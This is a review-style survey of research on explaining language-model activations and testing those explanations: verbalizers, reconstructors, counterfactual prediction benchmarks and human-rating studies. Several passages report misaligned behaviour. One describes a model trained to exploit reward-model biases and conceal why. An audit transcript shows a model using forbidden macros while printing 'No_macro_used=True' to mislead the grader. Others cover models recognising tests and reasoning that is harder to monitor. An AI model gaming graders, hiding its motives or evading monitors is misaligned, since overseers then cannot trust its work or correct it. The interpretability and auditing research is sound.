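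These results do not cover NLAs, and activation readers have improved. Karvonen and colleagues' more broadly trained oracles recovered some facts about invented people. But the same worry applies to NLAs, because the verbalizer starts as a copy of the target and shares its knowledge. When Anthropic audited the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that exploited its scoring model's biases, some explanations named a fictitious Oxford study that Haiku had been trained on. The NLA's training texts did not include the study, but the verbalizer could still have produced the name from its own weights.

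Bazzani and Mossing's test with facts about authors is the best counterevidence. They removed any document that stated or directly implied the answer, and Qwen3-8B did better with NLA explanations than with the text. The LatentQA reader did not beat the text in this comparison.

The comparison with a Qwen model that was given the original documents does not fully settle whether the verbalizer's advantage comes from access to the activations. The verbalizer had been trained to describe useful features of texts, and that Qwen model had not. A fairer baseline would be a copy of Qwen trained to write the same kind of description directly from the text. If it did as well as the verbalizer, the advantage would come from the training rather than the activations.

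The secret-word experiments avoid this difficulty. The verbalizer was based on the ordinary Qwen3-8B and had never been trained on the secrets. It read the activation at the start of the assistant's turn, before the model had produced any hints, so when the verbalizer named the secret word, the information must have come from the activation.

### Rewarding more than the average

Lek and colleagues trace part of the trouble to the reward itself. A standard reconstructor has to guess one activation. If the activation h and the guess u both have length 1, the error is

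‖h − u‖² = 2 − 2h·u

Many activations may fit the same explanation. If μ is their average, the lowest expected error is 2 − 2‖μ‖, so the best possible score depends only on μ.

In their example, the activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. Suppose it points right:

| Explanation | Directions still possible | Average μ | Lowest expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All four | (0, 0) | 2 |
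| "Horizontal" | Right, left | (0, 0) | 2 |
| "Right or up" | Right, up | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.59 |
| "Right" | Right | (1, 0) | 0 |

The explanation "horizontal" is true and rules out half the possible directions, but it earns no reward. If the reconstructor predicts that the activation points right, the error is 0 when it does and 4 when it points left, for an average of 2. The explanation "right or up" earns a large reward, even though it also rules out half the directions.

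The solution is to give the reconstructor a blurred copy of the activation as well as the explanation, so that the explanation gets credit for what it rules out. Suppose random noise with a standard deviation of 0.6 moves the activation from (1, 0) to (0.55, 0.5), which is about equally close to right and up. Without an explanation, the best estimate is about (0.48, 0.41), with a squared error of 0.44. "Horizontal" rules out up, so the best estimate becomes (0.91, 0) and the error falls to 0.01.

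Flow-NLA uses this as its training signal. The reconstructor receives the blurred activation x and the explanation z, and estimates the noise ε that the researchers added. The verbalizer's reward is

R(h, z) = −½ ∫ E‖ε − ε̂(x, λ, z)‖² dλ

Here ε̂ is the estimated noise, E is the average over random noise, and λ is the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio, which runs from −8 to 8. Most of the useful signal comes from intermediate noise levels, because with almost no noise the activation is visible and the explanation is unnecessary, while with almost pure noise the problem is again to guess the average.

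The new reward reduced confabulation without much loss of information. The table compares standard NLAs with Flow-NLAs, in that order:

| Target model | Questions about the text answered correctly | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Writing defects per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79.7% / 80.3% | 83.7% / 71.9% | 1.63 / 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.2% / 83.8% | 77.8% / 60.8% | 1.38 / 0.89 |
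| Apertus v1.5 8B | 77.5% / 78.4% | 81.3% / 72.8% | 1.50 / 0.75 |

Most claims still lack support, even in the best case. The four-direction example does not explain why false claims became rarer, because a false word that narrows down the possibilities would earn credit just as a true one would. Lek and colleagues accept that the reward can still favour unsupported wording, and that other differences between the runs make it hard to attribute the whole improvement to the new reward.

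### Rewarding accuracy and training a readable model

A more direct remedy is to reward true claims. Bazzani and Mossing first did this throughout training, and the explanations had fewer false claims because they became vague. For a text about a Korean-language event at Cornell, the standard NLA's explanation wrongly mentioned Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The NLA supervised in this way produced "academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language", which is correct but gives the auditor little information.

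They then added the reward only for a final 50 iterations. Claude Opus 4.8 compared each explanation with the text and four sampled continuations, and scored it from 1 to 9. The extra reward was β(s − 5)/4, where s is the score and β is set so that this term accounts for about half the variation in the total reward. Claims became substantially more accurate, and a vagueness rating rose only from 3.2 to 3.6.

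The NLA became worse at reporting concepts injected into the activations, the only meaningful loss in the tests. This may be because injected concepts are absent from the text, so an NLA trained to stay close to the text learns to omit them. That would be a serious problem for auditors, who read explanations to find what the text does not show. Training neither rewarded nor penalized claims about the model's inner state, so their accuracy may not have improved.

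Dingeto tried rewarding the verbalizer for claims that the reconstruction depends on. The reward went up because the verbalizer merged and rearranged sentences, while a separate check of individual claims found no improvement. Dingeto's alternative, RECAP, changes the target model instead:

total loss = language-modelling loss + w × prediction loss

During training, small linear predictors predict chosen facts about the input from the target's activations, and the weight w sets how much their accuracy counts in training. The target therefore learns to keep those facts easy to recover. In the template experiments, new NLAs trained on such models stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and no private codes appeared. The language-modelling loss rose by only 0.001.

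RECAP helped only partly on a real language model, Pythia-160M. Dingeto chose 64 words and trained the model to track whether they had occurred recently. Fresh classifiers could then detect the words with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 in an ordinary model. Only 44 percent of the words that a new verbalizer output had actually occurred, compared with 6 percent in the ordinary model. The classifiers were more reliable than the verbalizer's explanations and could be used to check them. They ranked true claims above false ones with an AUC of 0.965, compared with 0.823 without RECAP.

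RECAP has to be part of the target's training, and its effect fades within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning if the predictors are removed. RECAP shows that the model stores a fact, but not that the model uses it. When Dingeto altered the activations that held the chosen facts, the model's behaviour hardly changed. Developers also have to choose the facts in advance, so the method suits known concerns but is little help in finding a motive that nobody thought to look for.

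## Whether explanations help predict and diagnose behaviour

Researchers usually can't check an explanation of a model's behaviour against the true cause, which is rarely known, but they can test what the explanation implies the model would do with a different input. For example, if a model answered "40 milligrams" because it recognised the name of a medicine, swapping in a medicine with a different usual dose should change the answer. The altered input is called a counterfactual, and an explanation's counterfactual simulatability is how well it lets a reader predict what the model does with such inputs.

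### Predicting answers to altered questions

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, applied the idea to explanations that models give of their own answers. If a model's explanation for answering that eagles can fly is that all birds can, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. In a real example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, because people in Morocco do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that pork belly is not hard to find there. The explanation was sensible and factually correct, but it would mislead a reader about how GPT-4 answers such questions.

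Chen and colleagues measured two properties:

precision = correct predictions / counterfactuals for which the explanation implies an answer

generality = 1 − average similarity between two of these counterfactuals

Generality matters because an explanation that applies only to near-copies of the original question can be precise without being very informative. On yes-or-no questions, explanations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80 percent, with little difference between those written before the answer and those written after it. The test can detect bad explanations, since precision fell from 83 to 38 percent when the researchers forced a model to justify the answer it had not chosen.

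Precision did not correlate with how plausible people found an explanation. Training models to write explanations that people approve of may therefore not make the explanations more useful for predicting behaviour.

A reader might have predicted many of the answers from the questions alone, so a precision of 80 percent does not show how much the explanation contributed. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) therefore has the predictor answer twice, first after seeing the original question, the model's answer and the altered question, and then with the explanation added. The improvement from the first attempt to the second is the uplift. The first attempt serves the same purpose as the explanation-free baselines for fuzzing. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses the same two phases with both human users and language models.

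### Finding causes by editing prompts

To measure uplift, researchers need cases where they know how editing the prompt changes the model's behaviour. Most earlier studies planted a hint in the prompt, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and checked whether removing it changed the answer. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline called CHIVE to find more varied and natural cases.

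CHIVE samples 30 responses from a target model to each of 4,714 prompts, most of them from real chatbot conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 then screens the responses for unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30 percent of the time. One prompt contained a function, randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down and adds min. randomNum(10, 2) therefore returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma 3 27B gave the range as 2 to 9 and made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses.

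Next, Opus looks for the cause by editing the prompt, usually 10 to 15 times. After each edit, the target model writes 30 new responses, and a second model answers a fixed yes-or-no question about whether each response shows the behaviour. When Opus renamed the inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. Gemma had apparently inferred the range from the names instead of from the arithmetic.

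Finally, a judge model checks that the experiments support the explanation. CHIVE keeps investigations with an average rating of at least 8 out of 10. Each investigation costs about $1.90.

Karvonen and colleagues do not treat these explanations as ground truth, since many probably miss part of the cause. They use only the measured effects of the edits. They turn an edit into a claim that it would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. They leave out everything in between, where sampling noise could decide the answer. The randomNum investigation shows how the thresholds work:

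| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the error | Claim that the edit matters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | – |
| Rename the inputs "a" and "b" | 3% | True |
| Rename the inputs "upper" and "lower" | 57% | Left out |
| Add a comment saying what each input really does | 73% | False |
| Remove all the surrounding code | 93% | False |

The false claims are hard to dismiss because Opus had selected each edit as promising enough to try. Karvonen and colleagues also removed claims if the mechanism was vague, the edit changed several things at once, or they could not reproduce the effect. This left 1,294 of the 4,433 claims for Gemma.

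### Three tools without uplift

A predictor model reads the transcript and one claim, then estimates the probability that the claim is true. In the baseline condition, it has nothing else. In each of the other conditions, it can also use one tool up to five times. Depending on the condition, it can ask an activation oracle about a stretch of the transcript, read an NLA's explanations at up to 32 tokens per call, or see the 15 most active SAE features at each of up to 32 tokens. The SAE features come with their automatic explanations from Neuronpedia, so that condition also tests explanations of single units.

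The table shows how well each predictor separated true claims about Gemma from false ones, measured by AUC:

| What the predictor could use | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two made Gemini considerably worse. The tools also did not help on Qwen3-8B, with Opus as the predictor. Karvonen and colleagues tried to overturn the result in three ways, none of which produced any improvement. When they varied the number of tool calls and tokens, Opus's AUC stayed between 0.012 below and 0.004 above the baseline. They also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving each tool's prompts and settings, and they repeated the test with the discarded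 claims put back.

The predictors used the tools at least sometimes. In one case from an earlier run, Gemma had recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot generate text. The predictor had to estimate the probability that adding a reminder that the chatbot must reply in natural language would change the recommendation. The NLA's explanations never mentioned that MiniLM lacks this ability, so the predictor concluded that the reminder would probably have no effect and correctly lowered its estimate from 0.50 to 0.25.

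In another case, a user asked about streamers' goals without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's explanations suggested that Gemma was thinking of famous streamers, which include xQc, so the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference. Without the explanations, it had slightly favoured the right answer, apparently because the name appeared nowhere else in the prompt.

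A target model's own accounts of its behaviour did not improve predictions either when Karvonen and colleagues gave them to five predictors, from Gemma 3 12B to Opus 4.8. After the researchers trained the target on CHIVE's explanations, its accounts helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the accounts were confident, specific and often wrong.

### Causes and effects without the link

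A true claim in this evaluation identifies a part of the prompt that drives the behaviour. The tools nearly always described both that part and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. Karvonen and colleagues had a language model search the NLA's explanations for direct statements that the edited part of the prompt caused the behaviour. It found them for 3 of 479 true claims, or 0.6 percent. Searching the explanations of every token in the transcript raised the figure only to 1.2 percent, so the predictor's choice of tokens does not explain the low rate.

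For randomNum, an NLA could mention "max", "min" and the wrong range without indicating that the names produced the range. It would probably also mention other parts of the code, and the predictor would have to guess which parts mattered.

Weaker clues were more common. A second judge, which was not told which claims were true, found at least one explanation supporting the proposed link for 47 percent of true claims and 30 percent of false ones. These clues alone had an AUC of 0.60, but nearly all the information in them was already in the transcript. Adding them to the transcript-only prediction improved its AUC on these claims by 0.001, from 0.77.

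The predictor also tended to decide that an edit was irrelevant when the explanations did not connect it to the behaviour. With the NLA, Opus's accuracy rose from 74 to 81 percent on edits that had no effect and fell from 73 to 63 percent on edits that had an effect. An auditor who rules out a cause because the explanation doesn't mention it will make the same mistake.

### Auditing a deliberately misaligned model

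NLAs did much better in an experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, in which an automated auditor had to work out what was wrong with the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that exploits its scoring model's supposed biases. This version's training texts included documents about a fictitious Oxford paper that listed 52 such biases, including favouring chocolate in recipes and disfavouring advice to see a doctor. Further training taught it to act on 47 of them and to conceal the reason.

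The auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could talk to the model, and in different runs it also had an NLA, an SAE, a search tool for the training data, or a combination of these. The agent succeeded only if its report established that the model had learned of these biases as a documented phenomenon, so discovering a preference for chocolate was not enough.

Agents with an NLA could find this root cause without access to the training data, which agents with earlier tools could not do reliably. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed chocolate in it, read the explanations across the response and found the behaviour described as an instance of "known reward model biases". (A reward model scores responses during training.) NLAs also raised the success rate of agents that could search all the training data.

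SAEs did not reliably help in any combination. They had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. In earlier work, an SAE trained on data that included the documents about the Oxford paper enabled an auditor to succeed. Here, both the SAE and the NLA were trained only on general data, as they would be if auditors did not know what to look for.

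NLAs also did not significantly increase the number of individual biases that agents found. When agents could search only the data from the model's initial training, which included the fictitious documents, they found the answer almost at once with a query such as "reward model", and an NLA gave no further advantage.

Part of the success may also depend on the grading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues extended an earlier grader's rules to give credit for evidence from a model's internals, because the earlier grader had undervalued reports based on such evidence. The change is reasonable, and SAEs had the same chance to benefit from it. But it means that an NLA explanation containing the right phrase nearly counts as a success by itself. The verbalizer could also have produced the phrase from knowledge it inherited from the misaligned model, rather than from the activation. An auditor would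 still have learned something true about the model, but not whether this knowledge caused it to add chocolate to a particular recipe.

### Why the two results differ

The most convincing reason for the difference is that an implanted motive stands out. A request for an omelette recipe has nothing to do with reward models, so an explanation that mentions them points to something hidden. Auditors can use the same strategy on models with a secret word, by looking for concepts that appear nowhere in the conversation. In the randomNum case, the cause is two ordinary words in the prompt, so an explanation that mentions them is correct but gives the auditor no new information. Karvonen and colleagues also cite evidence that results on models with implanted behaviours vary considerably with the training method, which is another reason not to expect the same success on ordinary behaviour.

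Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend NLAs for generating hypotheses, whereas CHIVE tests whether a tool helps to judge a hypothesis that someone has already stated, so a tool could do badly on CHIVE and still be good at generating hypotheses. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that this is enough to justify the tools, because language models can generate hypotheses without them. They described four behaviours from the NLA case studies to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, without giving the causes, and asked for five possible causes of each. Both models' training data predated the NLA paper. For every behaviour, the published cause was among a model's first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts, which suggests that finding out which hypothesis is right is harder than generating plausible ones.

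The argument has merit, but the researchers wrote the descriptions after they knew the causes, and so knew which aspects of each behaviour to describe. Opus 4.5 ranked the faulty training data first among possible causes of the language switching in only 3 of 10 attempts. In the misaligned-model experiment, agents without an NLA could guess at the root cause but did not reliably establish it. Karvonen and colleagues accept that tools may be useful for generating hypotheses about fine-tuned models or for scanning many transcripts.

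Under CHIVE's rules, a predictor also may not change activations, only read them, and it may not edit the prompt, because running the edited prompt would reveal the answer. These restrictions are fair, but they exclude interventions, which are one of the main ways to check an explanation. Without the restrictions, an auditor who suspected that "max" and "min" caused Gemma's answer could remove those words from an NLA explanation, rebuild the activation from the edited text and see whether the answer changed.

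Nobody knows how well a read-only predictor could do, since some effects may be unpredictable without running the experiment. There was at least a little room for improvement, because two Qwen models that Karvonen and colleagues trained to predict the effects of edits on their own behaviour beat Opus with the transcript by 0.015 and 0.033 in AUC on the unfiltered claims. The Qwen models probably did not gain this advantage by consulting their own internal states. In a separate test, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same data about Qwen's behaviour, and Llama then predicted that behaviour as well as Qwen did. Qwen likewise predicted Llama's behaviour as well as Llama did when both were trained on data about Llama.

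When an auditor can edit the prompt, doing so makes more sense than relying on an explanation. Explanations from activations would be most valuable where no clean edit exists, for example in deciding whether a model's unspoken suspicion of being tested changed its behaviour. CHIVE cannot test such cases directly, but its result is a reason for caution about them, because the tools failed to identify causes even when researchers could check the answer.

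### Use in audits and monitoring

Laboratories already use explanations in such cases. When Anthropic audited Claude Mythos Preview before release, one training transcript showed the model using macros in a task that forbade them and including the line "No_macro_used=True" in its script. The NLA's explanations described this line as a way to mislead whoever graded the task, but the model's written output mentioned no such reasoning. Anyone reading the script can see that the line is false, but the claim that the model meant to mislead comes only from the explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report no separate test of that claim.

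In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers used an NLA on a problem where the model's calculations kept giving 24 but it repeatedly answered 48. They already suspected that the model had memorised the problem with a wrong answer. According to Karvonen and colleagues, auditors investigating concerns such as evaluation awareness and reasoning about rewards also usually begin with a hypothesis, which the tool then supports.

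According to Karvonen and colleagues, in the system cards (the reports that companies publish with new models) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic uses interpretability tools to look for unspoken evaluation awareness, negative emotions and reasoning about graders. Most of the examples come with warnings about how far to trust them.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes an intervention that provided stronger evidence in the Sonnet 4.5 audit. Anthropic's existing tests had measured a misalignment rate of 0 percent, but the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with evaluation awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 percent. The experiment changed the supposed cause and measured the effect on behaviour, which cannot be done by reading explanations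 alone. It did not depend on a written explanation of any activation.

Demand for these methods is growing because models reveal less of their reasoning in writing. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from trying to understand neural networks completely to work that could improve safety within 18 months. The new priorities include detecting misalignment that a model does not put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

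Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues plan to use NLAs to check for unspoken evaluation awareness in future pre-release audits. A missed warning from a monitor is worse than a false alarm, because an alarm prompts people to investigate and they can then confirm or reject it with other methods, while nothing prompts them to investigate a missed warning.

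The computation that NLAs require makes missed warnings more likely. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation it explains. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it infeasible to explain every token that a model produces during reinforcement learning, and impractical to explain every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Transcripts of that length are common in audits. Monitoring that relies on NLAs can therefore cover only selected tokens and may miss the important ones, as happened in the blackmail test.

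## Checking explanations with human raters and researchers

In audits and in routine scoring, language models often judge what other language models have written. Kim and colleagues call this a self-referential loop, in which errors the models share can go unnoticed. Suppose an explainer describes a feature as active on "quantities". The feature activates on measurements such as "40 milligrams" but not on counts such as "40 patients", and most people would take "quantities" to cover both. If the scorer uses the word as narrowly as the explainer did, it will predict the activations correctly, and the explanation will get a high score even though it would mislead a human reader. A model might also write explanations that deliberately mislead whoever checks them.

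Simulation, detection and fuzzing compare the scorer's predictions with real activations, so they are not entirely circular. The risk of circularity is greater when a judge model rates an explanation's quality directly, because there is then no check on the rating from outside the models.

### People as explainers and graders

In 2023, Bills and colleagues hired contractors to write and evaluate explanations of neurons. OpenAI reported that more capable explainers scored higher, but that even GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the team also checked that people preferred higher-scoring explanations. Much better explainers now exist. EleutherAI later found that language models and people gave similar explanations of SAE features.

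Newer studies mostly ask whether a language model grades explanations as a person would. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, studied models that send each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts, and wrote explanations of which tokens each expert receives. Two people and a language model used the explanations to label the same 150 texts. The two people agreed on 81 percent of the texts, and the people and the model agreed on 86 percent. Since some of this agreement would occur by chance, the researchers also report Cohen's kappa:

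κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.49 between the two people and 0.60 between the people and the model. The first figure implies that the two people would have agreed on about 62 percent of the texts by chance. Both values are uncertain by about 0.15, so the study cannot show that the model was more consistent than the people, but it suggests that replacing one person with the model would have made little difference.

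In *C²R* (2026), three people wrote their own explanations of 30 SAE features and predicted which of 15 texts would activate each one. Their predictions matched those of GPT-5-mini 97.3 percent of the time, but the resulting scores for individual features had an average correlation of only 0.74. The correlation can be this low despite the high agreement because a single different answer changes a feature's score by almost 7 percentage points, and average scores were around 92 percent, which leaves little room for features to differ. A model judge can therefore give a reliable average score and still rank features differently from a person.

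People and models agree less on questions that need more judgement. Liu and colleagues had two annotators check their agent's work on 40 features. The annotators agreed with each other on 92.5 percent of pass-or-fail decisions, and with the agent on 92.5 and 95 percent. But they gave the same label to the relation between a feature's input and its output only 70 percent of the time, so the published shares of features with matching, connected and unrelated meanings are approximate.

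*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) found a similar difference for explanations of circuits, which are groups of model parts that perform a task together. Kappa between people and model judges was 0.86 for accuracy in identifying the task and 0.75 for the quality of the description, but 0.48 for whether an agent's plan for testing its explanation was sound. People also agreed less with one another about the soundness of these plans.

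Agreement alone does not show who is right, but the intruder test has a known answer. Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves, and when they went from 56 to 105 features, their accuracy and its correlation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's hardly changed. They scored higher, at 78 percent, when the non-intruder texts came from the strongest activations. Claude generally scored lower than they did, which they see as a sign that models are not relying on convoluted patterns that people would miss.

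Paulo and Belrose call human evaluation the gold standard. This is reasonable for judging whether a text fits an explanation, since explanations are written for people. Human judgment is a less reasonable standard for what activates a feature, because the activations are the evidence and people can misread them. Even these two specialists chose the wrong text about a third of the time.

### Ratings beyond the strongest activations

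Raters who see only the strongest activations cannot tell whether an explanation is too broad or misses weaker activations. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore used human labels to estimate the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of the concept across 50,000 images. The correlation can be written as an average over all the images:

ρ = average of āᵢ × c̄ᵢ

Here āᵢ is the number of standard deviations by which the activation on image i exceeds the mean, and c̄ᵢ is the same for the concept label. If a concept appears in one image in a thousand, a random sample of 180 images has an 84 percent chance of not including it at all. Their weighted selection of images, called importance sampling, avoids this:

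ρ ≈ average over the chosen images of (pᵢ / qᵢ) × āᵢ × c̄ᵢ

In this formula, pᵢ is the chance of choosing image i in a uniform random draw and qᵢ is the chance actually used. An image that is 50 times as likely to be chosen as in a uniform draw gets one fiftieth of the weight, so choosing it more often does not bias the result. The estimate is most stable when qᵢ is proportional to the size of āᵢ × c̄ᵢ. SigLIP, an image model that takes little compute to run, estimates the labels in advance. In the final version of *Beyond Top Activations*, a fifth of the sampling is uniform, so every image has some chance of being chosen.

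The final version, with a larger test, estimates that importance sampling cuts costs about thirteenfold, down from about thirtyfold in the earlier estimate. It also raises the estimated error rate of raters from 13 to 23 percent and lowers the estimated saving from combining their answers from about fivefold to threefold. Together, the two methods reduce the cost of the final study from about $90,000 to $2,160.

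The benefit of importance sampling depends on how accurately SigLIP recognises the concept. The supplement to *Beyond Top Activations* reports that, for concepts SigLIP recognises almost perfectly, importance sampling reduced the average error with 180 images from 68 to 9 percent. For concepts on which SigLIP performs close to chance, the error was about 27 percent with or without importance sampling. The method therefore saves the most human effort on concepts that a model can already label, where human raters are least needed.

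Raters often disagree. On ten test neurons, Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, was 0.40 for crowd workers and 0.77 for three of the researchers. For crowd workers in the main study, it was 0.19 and 0.27. Some explanations in that study, such as "Undetermined Selectivity", gave them nothing definite to look for.

To combine the answers, the researchers use Bayes' rule. If k of m raters say that the concept is present, the probability that it really is present is

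P = β(1 − η)ᵏηᵐ⁻ᵏ / [β(1 − η)ᵏηᵐ⁻ᵏ + (1 − β)ηᵏ(1 − η)ᵐ⁻ᵏ]

where η is the error rate of raters and β is the probability before anyone has answered. Suppose two of three raters say yes and η is 0.23. With a starting probability of 5 percent, the result is 15 percent, because false alarms are common when a concept is rare. With a starting probability of 90 percent, the result is 97 percent. A majority vote would treat the two images alike.

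The researchers calculated results with a starting probability of 5 percent for every image, so that the labels came only from people, and again with SigLIP's estimates as the starting probabilities. They compared five explanation methods on 100 neurons from each of two vision models, with 180 images per explanation and three raters per image. The table shows average correlations, with human-only labels first and SigLIP-assisted labels second:

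| Method | How it explains a neuron | ResNet-50 | ViT-B-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | Fits concepts to the whole range of activations | 0.126 / 0.180 | 0.102 / 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Chooses a concept with an image–text model | 0.102 / 0.136 | 0.093 / 0.157 |
| INVERT | Chooses the dataset label with the best AUC | 0.098 / 0.147 | 0.064 / 0.117 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | Language model describes the strongest images | 0.101 / 0.118 | 0.069 / 0.090 |
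| MAIA | Agent runs experiments on images | 0.088 / 0.099 | 0.056 / 0.126 |

Linear Explanations came first in every column, but it uses SigLIP to find concepts, so SigLIP-assisted labels may account for part of its lead. With human-only labels, its lead over CLIP-Dissect was not statistically significant on either model, though its lead over the other three methods was.

Methods based on language models did no better than simpler ones. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that these methods focus on strong activations, which makes their explanations too specific, and that their explanations vary more in quality. The comparison used Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o, so it provides little evidence about newer models. *Beyond Top Activations* adds that such methods might do better on SAE features, and that crowd workers may favour simple explanations over correct ones that require specialist knowledge.

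Human labels were not always more accurate than a model's. *Beyond Top Activations* found that, on test images with known labels, SigLIP alone was about as accurate as 800 human ratings per neuron. The main study collected 540 per explanation. The researchers recommend using the model alone for budgets below 100 ratings, combining it with human raters for 100 to 1,000, and using human raters alone above 1,000. These thresholds come from everyday categories chosen because they were fairly unambiguous. Less familiar subjects would probably need human raters at smaller budgets.

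### Explainers and metrics as independent coders

Crowd workers can judge whether a picture shows a lizard, but finding out why an explanation of an SAE feature failed takes more expertise. Kim and colleagues built DECODE, a visual tool for interpretability researchers that treats language models and metrics like the coders in qualitative research. When several people code the same interviews independently, researchers take agreement between them as a sign of reliability.

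Each feature has explanations from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Each explanation has a fuzzing score, a detection score and an embedding score, which measures whether activating texts are closer in meaning to the explanation than other texts are. The program also splits the explanations into phrases and groups similar ones. If explainer e wrote pₑ phrases, each of them has a weight of 1/pₑ. The consensus score for three explainers is

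S = ⅓ × Σ [(number of explainers in the group − 1) / 2] × (total weight of the group)

where the sum runs over the groups. Suppose Llama describes feature 4,127 as "oven temperatures" and "cooking instructions", GPT as "temperatures for baking", and Gemini as "page numbers". The program groups the two phrases about temperatures, whose weights are ½ and 1. This group contributes ½ × 1.5 = 0.75, the phrases that stand alone contribute nothing, and S is 0.25. If all three had written "oven temperatures in recipes", S would be 1, although that explanation is wrong about most of the feature's activations.

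Agreement is good evidence only if the coders make different mistakes. If three coders each err on 20 percent of features, their majority is wrong on about 10 percent when their errors are independent, but on 20 percent when they all err on the same features. Kim and colleagues recognise that explainers may share biases and include the metrics as a second check. But Llama is both one of the explainers and the scorer for fuzzing and detection. The researchers expect yes-or-no tasks to reduce any preference it has for its own explanations. The inactive texts are also random, so an explanation that is too broad could still pass.

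The user works through three stages. The first compares pairs of features with similar directions to find concepts that the SAE has split arbitrarily. The second asks whether the explanations fit the texts that activate a feature. The third looks for the cause when they do not. Every feature ends up in one of five categories:

| Category | Meaning | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept at an arbitrary boundary | Retrain the SAE |
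| Well-explained | The explanations fit the shared pattern | Keep the feature |
| Missed syntax | The explanations omit a surface pattern, such as a word ending | Rewrite the explanation |
| Missed context | The explanations omit a shared topic or tone | Rewrite the explanation |
| Noisy activation | The texts have no visible pattern in common | Retrain the SAE or discard the feature |

In one case of incoherent splitting, a feature activated on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", while another activated on "state". Each feature had an accurate explanation, and a researcher could see the problem only by comparing the two.

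Nobody could label thousands of features this way, so DECODE trains a classifier on the user's labels and applies it to the rest. DECODE first suggests typical features for the user to label, then ones the classifier is uncertain about, and finally ones on which other classifiers disagree with it. In the second and third stages, the classifier's input is 11 numbers for each feature, including summaries of the feature's scores, consensus and activations. This input excludes the texts, so two features with similar numbers get the same label even if their explanations fail for different reasons.

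### Three researchers and 16,384 features

Kim and colleagues tested DECODE with three interpretability researchers, P1, P2 and P3, on all 16,384 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. Each spent about two hours labelling and gave between 85 and 106 features a final category by hand. Each of these features therefore stood in for roughly 150 to 190 others. The table shows the number of features in each category for P1, P2 and P3:

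| Category | Labelled by hand | After automatic labelling |
|---|---|---|
| Incoherent splitting | 26 / 16 / 14 | 57 / 18 / 42 |
| Well-explained | 41 / 40 / 61 | 8,403 / 7,567 / 7,319 |
| Missed syntax | 3 / 6 / 4 | 70 / 1,187 / 820 |
| Missed context | 2 / 3 / 2 | 731 / 243 / 590 |
| Noisy activation | 16 / 20 / 25 | 7,123 / 7,369 / 7,613 |

In all three sessions, about half the features were labelled "well-explained" and most of the failures "noisy activation". Kim and colleagues conclude that the SAE caused most failures and that better prompts for the explainers would not fix them. The hand labels support this conclusion, but "noisy" means only that a researcher saw no pattern in the activating texts. Some of these features may respond to several unrelated concepts or have a clear effect on the model's output, and Kim and colleagues accept that such features may need a separate category.

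To measure the quality of the labels, one of the paper's authors and Claude Opus 4.8 separately labelled the 233 features that at least one researcher had labelled by hand. The author then read Claude's reasons and decided on the final labels without seeing the researchers' labels. Kim and colleagues describe these final labels as a standard for comparison, not as ground truth. Using Claude also brings a language model back into the process that human oversight was meant to check.

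They report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five categories, which gives rare categories as much weight as common ones:

| Source of the labels | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Scores alone, with fixed thresholds | 0.36 |
| One researcher, all labels | 0.37–0.41 |
| One researcher, hand labels only | 0.60–0.65 |
| One researcher, automatic labels only | 0.23–0.29 |
| Two researchers combined | 0.50–0.54 |
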